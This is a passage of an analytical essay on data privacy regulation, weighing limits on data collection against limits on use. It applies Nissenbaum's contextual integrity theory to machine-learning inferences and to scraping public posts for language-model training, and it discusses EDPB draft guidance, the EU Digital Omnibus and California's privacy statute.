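Another of Schneier's commenters worried that limits on collection would protect the powerful, for example by stopping a grassroots group from compiling a politician's misdeeds. A blunt limit could do this, but contextual integrity would not justify one, since, as Nissenbaum points out in her 2019 article, voters are entitled to know how their representatives vote.

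### The risks of stored data

Brookman and Hans, who worked at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, give reasons for limiting collection that don't depend on any theory of freedom. They list five risks that begin when a company gathers personal data. Criminals may steal the data. Employees may abuse their access. A Google engineer, for example, spied on several minors' accounts, including their chats and call logs, and used what he found to manipulate them. The company or a new owner may later use the data in ways its customers would not want. Governments may demand the data, often without showing an independent judge any ground for suspicion. And people who feel watched may become less willing to speak freely or try out controversial ideas.

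They argue that a company's internal controls can fully deal with only one of these problems, unwanted later uses, because the others are outside the company's control. Even then, the company may weaken its controls or go bankrupt. They cite Toysmart, a failed online toy store that tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. Many of the companies that American regulators had pursued over privacy already had extensive compliance programs.

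This argument doesn't apply directly to use regulation, because a statute is stronger than a company's internal policy. A law could have stopped Toysmart's sale regardless of what its owners wanted. It could also forbid government agencies to use commercial data without a warrant, although the government would then be enforcing a restriction on itself. But a use rule does little about theft, since thieves already break the law and a further ban on using the stolen data won't deter many of them. Punishment may discourage insiders like the Google engineer, who wasn't acting on company policy, but it can't undo what they have done.

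The evidence for the last risk, that people change their behavior, is weaker. Brookman and Hans cite Michel Foucault's account of the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and an Obama administration statement that consumers may avoid new technology if they are worried. They don't measure how many people change their behavior. But they reasonably argue that use rules don't reassure the average user, because she can't see whether a company's controls are good.

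Most of these risks grow with how much data a company keeps and for how long, so a strict duty to delete data would remove much of the danger without forbidding collection. Brookman and Hans call deletion almost certainly the most effective internal control. A duty to delete is a middle position between Nissenbaum's and PCAST's. Brookman and Hans say that people have an interest in controlling collection, but they don't claim that this interest always outweighs a company's interest in the data or that every act of collection needs express consent.

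### Regulating by harm and risk

Bambauer offers a more developed alternative than the 2014 reports did. She contrasts two approaches to privacy law. One treats personal data like property, so others need the person's permission to collect or use it. The other, which she prefers, resembles accident law. People are generally free to drive but are liable when they drive dangerously. Similarly, companies would generally be free to collect and use information, but a judge, legislature or agency would forbid practices whose risks outweigh their benefits.

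Her scheme sorts practices into three categories. Some would be illegal in themselves. Others would fall into "safe harbors" where no consent is necessary, such as fraud detection, internal research and, more controversially, targeted advertising. Regulators or courts would judge the rest case by case, based on the likely harm, the benefits, the company's motives and whether it recorded more than it needed.

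Bambauer partly agrees with Nissenbaum. She cites Nissenbaum's work for the view that consent is neither necessary for privacy nor automatically sufficient. Bambauer would also ban several acts of collection, including wiretapping, upskirt photography and the recording of private spaces. She reasons that people will be less candid with one another if uninvited observers can listen in, which is close to Nissenbaum's argument about intercepting phone calls. Bambauer's proposal keeps some limits on collection and leaves other collection presumptively legal, so it isn't use-only regulation.

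Nissenbaum presumes against a flow that breaks an established norm, but Bambauer doesn't think breaking a norm is enough to justify that presumption. Bambauer's example is a lawsuit over Facebook's "like" buttons, which let the company track users across other websites, even after they had logged out. The court held that the plaintiffs had to show a breach of reasonable expectations and that the intrusion was "highly offensive," which involves weighing the harm, the motives and the public interest. Bambauer approves of that second requirement. Nissenbaum weighs many of the same things, but she starts with the burden on the company.

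Domination has no obvious place in Bambauer's scheme, because she wants liability only where a practice foreseeably causes concrete and unjustified harm. To guard against powerful companies, she relies on a neutral authority to write and apply the rules. She compares this to product safety law, in which manufacturers don't get to decide what counts as a negligent design. The comparison is fair, but people may never find out what a company did with their data, whereas someone who falls from a defective ladder knows she fell. Bambauer acknowledges deep questions about who should make these judgments and whether they would have the necessary information, and she doesn't choose between courts, legislatures and agencies.

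In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove also argues that the law should focus on harm and risk. He objects to giving special protection to "sensitive" categories of data. In a passage Bambauer quotes, he says that treating all situations alike often protects people too little where the risk is high and burdens companies with pointless restrictions where it is low. Nissenbaum likewise rejects accounts that make privacy depend on a single factor such as sensitivity. But she would look at the other parameters of the flow, and she can find a violation even where nobody suffers any further harm.

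In practice, Solove may be closer to Nissenbaum than to Bambauer, who complains that his idea of harm is far too broad. By her account, he counts anxiety about what might follow from a disclosure as a harm, and suggests that predictions based on personal data are risky because they may be wrong. He also helped draft the data privacy principles of the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, which forbid "significantly unexpected" processing even if no harm is foreseeable. Bambauer thinks companies under such rules would have little more freedom than under the GDPR. A harm-based law can therefore be almost as strict about collection as Nissenbaum would like, if lawmakers count the risk of theft, or people's dependence on the collector's restraint, as a harm.

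## What the argument implies for gathering machine-learning data

A law that restricts only sensitive data, such as diagnoses, does little good if companies can infer the diagnoses from unrestricted data. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large data sets and applies them to new cases, makes this much easier. In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum considers how privacy norms should apply to such inferences.

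### The data food chain

Nissenbaum compares these inferences to a food chain, in which animals depend on those below them. In a data food chain, analysts derive "higher-order" data from "lower-order" data. The terms are relative. For example, a customer's purchases are higher-order than the mouse clicks she made to order them, but lower-order than the pregnancy that a shop infers from them.

People made such inferences long before machine learning. In the 1980s, US agencies could compare a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees and suspect anyone on both of fraud. The practice alarmed Congress, which responded with a law on computer matching in 1988. But an official who compared two lists knew in advance what an overlap would mean. With machine learning, an analyst can discover a connection that nobody suspected and apply it to people who weren't in the original data.

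Target analyzed its purchase records in this way to identify pregnant customers. Nissenbaum says the news shocked people because the purchases that revealed a pregnancy seemed unrelated to it, and because people hadn't realized that an ordinary department store could discover something so intimate.

Nissenbaum says the usual defense of such practices has three premises. The first is that customers gave the company their purchase data in return for a service, under a privacy policy. The second is that the data are now the company's property, which it may trade or combine with other data. The third is that a company that draws conclusions from its own data is merely thinking, which nobody has a right to prevent. If all three are true, anyone allowed to hold the purchase records is also allowed to know about the pregnancy.

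Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold simple data does not cover whatever a company can infer from them, and that to think otherwise is to "confuse what is possible with what is morally defensible." Norms about who may learn of a pregnancy, and how, still apply when a retailer infers it from other data. Similarly, if the norm is that Facebook may learn a user's sexual orientation only from the user's own posts, Facebook breaches it by inferring her orientation from her network of friends.

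Inference doesn't quite fit Nissenbaum's theory, because a norm's five parameters include a sender, and Target inferred that a customer was pregnant without anyone sending it that information. She seems aware that the theory needs some addition to cover inference, since she mentions a project with three colleagues to develop a concept of "origin" for cases where the type of information no longer gives enough protection.

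The argument also doesn't yet support limits on collection. A law could let Target keep its purchase records but forbid it to look for pregnancies in them. An advocate of use regulation could accept such a law if "use" included analysis, which it did not in PCAST's framework.

### Moving limits down the chain

Nissenbaum argues that limits on inferring sensitive information can extend to collecting the data it is inferred from. If pregnancy deserves strict protection, then purchases of vitamins and toiletries, which can reveal it, may deserve more protection than they would otherwise get. She knows some readers will find this absurd, but replies that governments and the public have accepted similar changes before.

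The belated restrictions on Social Security numbers gained support once the numbers were found to enable identity fraud. Police had long felt free to collect telephone metadata, such as which numbers a person calls, because they don't include what anyone said. After Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance in 2013, many people demanded tighter limits on what phone companies pass to the government. Outside privacy, Nissenbaum cites ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that terrorists have used in bombs. In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security proposed requiring buyers of more than a set amount to register.

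The fertilizer rule is a useful model because it still lets farmers buy fertilizer. By analogy, a shop could still keep receipts for refunds, but a company that wanted years of purchase records on millions of people would need authorization or an audit.

But regulators know which chemicals make bombs, and they have no comparable list for data. Nissenbaum mentions a reported correlation between buying premium birdseed and being creditworthy. If every piece of data inherited the strictest norm that applies to anything someone could infer from it, hardly any could be collected freely. She avoids this result by denying that norms transfer automatically between data and inferences, in either direction, so someone has to evaluate each case. That is sensible, but it gives regulators much less guidance than the phrase "limits move down" suggests.

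Machine learning can also produce groups that have no ordinary name. Data brokers invented the category "rural everlasting" for older, less educated rural people with low net worth. Nissenbaum thinks such a label deserves the same scrutiny as "heart disease," since companies treat people differently because of either. She adds that a model could sort people by their vulnerability to some kind of treatment without anyone forming a concept of the group. A rule listing forbidden inferences would not cover this sorting, since nobody could name the inference, but a limit on the data that go into the model would still have some effect.

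### Actuarial harms and the burden of proof

Nissenbaum ends the article with a few general principles. The first is that norms can change as data move up or down the chain. She also says companies should open their inferences to inspection, such as working out where someone lives from GPS traces, so that people get "no unpleasant surprises." Companies should be able to explain the results in meaningful terms and should answer for inferences that breach norms or carelessly single people out.

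Nissenbaum's last principle puts the burden of proof on data processors. They would have to show that their computations, including machine learning, meet the expectations of individuals and society and cause no harm, intended or not. She counts "actuarial harms to the unlucky false positives and false negatives" among these harms (2017, p. 25).

Suppose an insurer uses a model to predict heart disease. A healthy customer the model wrongly flags pays a higher premium, and a sick one it misses gets no offer of preventive care. Both are worse off even if the model is accurate on average and everyone at the insurer means well.

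Taken literally, a "no harm" standard would prohibit almost every predictive model, because all models make mistakes. A more reasonable standard would require a company to show that its model's errors are rare enough, mild enough and distributed fairly enough for the benefits to justify them. This resembles the weighing of risks and benefits that Bambauer favors, except that the company would have to make the case.

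The principle concerns the outcomes of computations, so it would mainly regulate use. It affects collection only if regulators apply it before a company gathers any data. A company could hardly prove that a computation will be harmless when it hasn't yet decided what to compute, so Mundie's proposal to keep data for undiscovered uses would not satisfy the principle.

### Scraping public posts to train language models

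Developers of language models get much of their training text by scraping, or copying web pages with automated tools. Nissenbaum's 2019 article does not discuss scraping, so what follows applies her theory and does not report her own view. But her reply about the shopping cart rejects the premise that would help scrapers most, which is that anyone may do anything with public information. Her research with Martin found that people have strong expectations about some facts in public records, such as whether someone voted in the last election.

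A woman might post on a public forum for people with epilepsy, describing a drug's side effects and mentioning that her brother has the same condition. She expects other patients and a few curious strangers to read the post. People on the forum share information to help each other and get help, and she can probably delete her post later. When a scraper copies the page for an AI company, the subjects and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient and the transmission principle change. The company is now the recipient, and the post is copied by machine, without notice and with no practical way for her to withdraw it. Her brother never agreed even to the original post.

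The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, lists several risks of such collection in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A model may memorize personal data and reproduce them. It may also help someone infer new facts about a person or identify the author of an anonymous post, especially if it can search the web. Such identification is a move up the data food chain. The board adds that indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and censor themselves. On a patient forum, self-censorship would damage the context's purpose, because patients learn less from one another if they stop being frank.

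The developer also has a good case. It wants general patterns of language and knowledge and isn't interested in this woman, whose post is a tiny part of the training data. A model that has learned from many patients' accounts may answer the next patient's question better, which serves the purposes of healthcare too. A technology useful for almost everything could do very well on Nissenbaum's three-layer evaluation. The developer also gains less power over the woman than Google gained over the residents whose private messages it recorded, since anyone could already read her post.

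However, the small contribution of each post also weakens the case for collecting it, because leaving it out would hardly affect the model. The developer would have to show that it needs posts of this kind in bulk.

Contextual integrity therefore shouldn't yield one answer for the whole public web. Someone who writes a blog post about tax policy wants to influence strangers, and a politician's official statements are meant for everybody. Training on these texts departs much less from their writers' expectations than training on a patient forum does. The best way to apply the theory is to choose sources by context. This rules out what the EDPB calls untargeted scraping, in which a crawler follows every link it finds, so its operator has only a limited idea of what personal data it is gathering.

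A use rule might require the company to stop its model from revealing anything about the woman. But the EDPB notes that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. This is a strong reason to remove the data before training. A developer could still copy the whole forum and filter the copy before training, so the case for filtering before collection depends on the risks of storing the unfiltered copy.

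### Whether machine learning needs unrestricted collection

More personal data does not always improve a model, which weakens the case for big data exceptionalism. In *SoK*, a systematic review of data minimization in machine learning, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) write that unchecked collection can violate people's rights while bringing "minimal benefits" to the model, and that careful minimization often improves performance and reduces computing and storage costs. Engineers have long selected and pruned data for these gains, without thinking of it as privacy protection.

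The review sorts techniques by what they remove. Its running example is a hospital that pays a cloud company to train a model to predict a disease. The hospital could collect fewer patients' records, which lowers the risk to patients as a group but leaves each patient whose records it does collect fully exposed. It could collect less about each patient, for instance by omitting some attributes or recording an age range instead of an exact age. Or it could convert the records into a compact numerical form that people can't interpret.

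The dispute over collection depends more on when the hospital does this. In federated learning, training happens on the patients' own devices, and the full records never leave them. But a hospital that wants to generate synthetic patients, or to publish a protected version of its records, generally has to gather real records in full detail first. Central differential privacy, another common technique, protects people from those who see the finished model, but it relies on everyone who handled the data earlier being trustworthy. Unlike federated learning, these techniques minimize what later parties see but leave the original collection untouched, so PCAST could have endorsed them.

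Staab and colleagues also point out that protecting data at an early stage often guards against later threats too. If an untrustworthy hospital never receives the full records, thieves can't steal them from its servers and the cloud company can't misuse them. Protection at the last stage doesn't prevent earlier leaks. This gives Nissenbaum's side a technical argument for limiting collection, although Staab and colleagues note that federated learning and similar methods don't suit every task.

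According to the review, the number of sensitive attributes a company holds is a poor measure of risk because attributes correlate. The data food chain has the same implication. For example, deleting the field "pregnant" from a customer database accomplishes little if the database still records vitamin purchases that can suggest a customer is pregnant.

The review refutes the claim that learning in general requires unrestricted collection, but none of this proves that developers could build the best language models with much less personal data. According to the review, privacy and usefulness conflict at the extreme, and critics doubt whether large language models can stay competitive under data minimization. How much limits on collection would harm the largest models is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between removing phone numbers and removing every personal story on the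 web.

### Training data under European law

In the EU, a company needs a legal ground before it scrapes personal data. The EDPB's draft says that consent will rarely be a valid ground, because a scraper has no relationship with the people concerned. Publishing a post doesn't count as consent, and neither does a website's failure to block scrapers. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. They can do so only if they have a lawful and specific interest, such as developing a chatbot, they need the data for that interest, and people's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

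Requiring a legal ground limits collection, as do several measures that the EDPB recommends before scraping starts. It advises developers to define what they are looking for, filter out categories such as bank transactions, and avoid sites used mainly by minors and sites whose owners signal that they object to scraping. Other measures apply later, such as preventing a model from reproducing its training data. A company can cite both kinds when it argues that its interests prevail. European law therefore lets safeguards on use help justify collection, which is a compromise between Nissenbaum's position and PCAST's.

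The EDPB agrees with Nissenbaum that notice has limited value. A company can't assume that people reasonably expect what it does just because it has fulfilled its duty to inform them. But the board's draft illustrates her complaint that data minimization means little when the collector chooses the purpose. The draft says the principle "does not prohibit" training on large volumes of data, and a developer whose purpose is to build a general-purpose model can claim to need almost any text. The board took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

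The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that a new Article 88bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest. People would keep the right to object.

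For sensitive data such as health information, the Council's text combines limits on collection and use with a duty to delete. Companies could not deliberately gather such data for training, and they would have to delete any they found in their datasets. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A company whose scraper copied the epilepsy forum by accident might qualify for this exception, but one that sought out patient forums should not.

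Critics and supporters read the main provision differently. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls it "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the group he founded. The group says the law would automatically presume that an AI company's interest prevails. Cornelißen says the balancing test would remain, because it is part of the legal ground that the article invokes. If Cornelißen is right, "automatically" is an exaggeration, though a company could still cite a statute that names its activity as one that can qualify.

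Schrems's other complaint is harder to answer. He says that people heard for decades that companies would at most use their data for advertising, and that the new article would open those data, including old chats and social media posts, to AI projects. This is an example of the danger that a legislature will relax limits on use after companies have collected the data.

The amendment is not yet law, so in December 2026 companies that scrape personal data must still satisfy the current GDPR. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the Council can't begin negotiations before then. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but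 Germany's main objection concerned trade secrets.

### California's limit on collection

California's privacy statute, which Staab and colleagues quote, offers a contrast. It requires that a business's "collection, use, retention, and sharing" of personal information be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purposes for which the business collected or processed it. It also forbids further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. The necessity and proportionality requirement applies both to collection and to what follows, while the ban on incompatible processing regulates use. A pharmacy that asked for customers' complete medical histories to deliver cough syrup would violate the limit on collection. If it had good reason to hold a history but then trained an advertising model on it, the ban on incompatible processing would be the more obvious obstacle.

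California's rule restricts scraping much less. Its definition of personal information excludes anything a business reasonably believes a consumer has lawfully made available to the general public. The woman's forum post would probably be excluded, so an AI company could copy it without having to show a need for it. The GDPR has no such general exclusion, and the EDPB applies the regulation to public posts. California's lawmakers limited collection, but they also accepted the premise that people have no privacy claim over what others can already see, which Nissenbaum has opposed since her earliest work on public surveillance.
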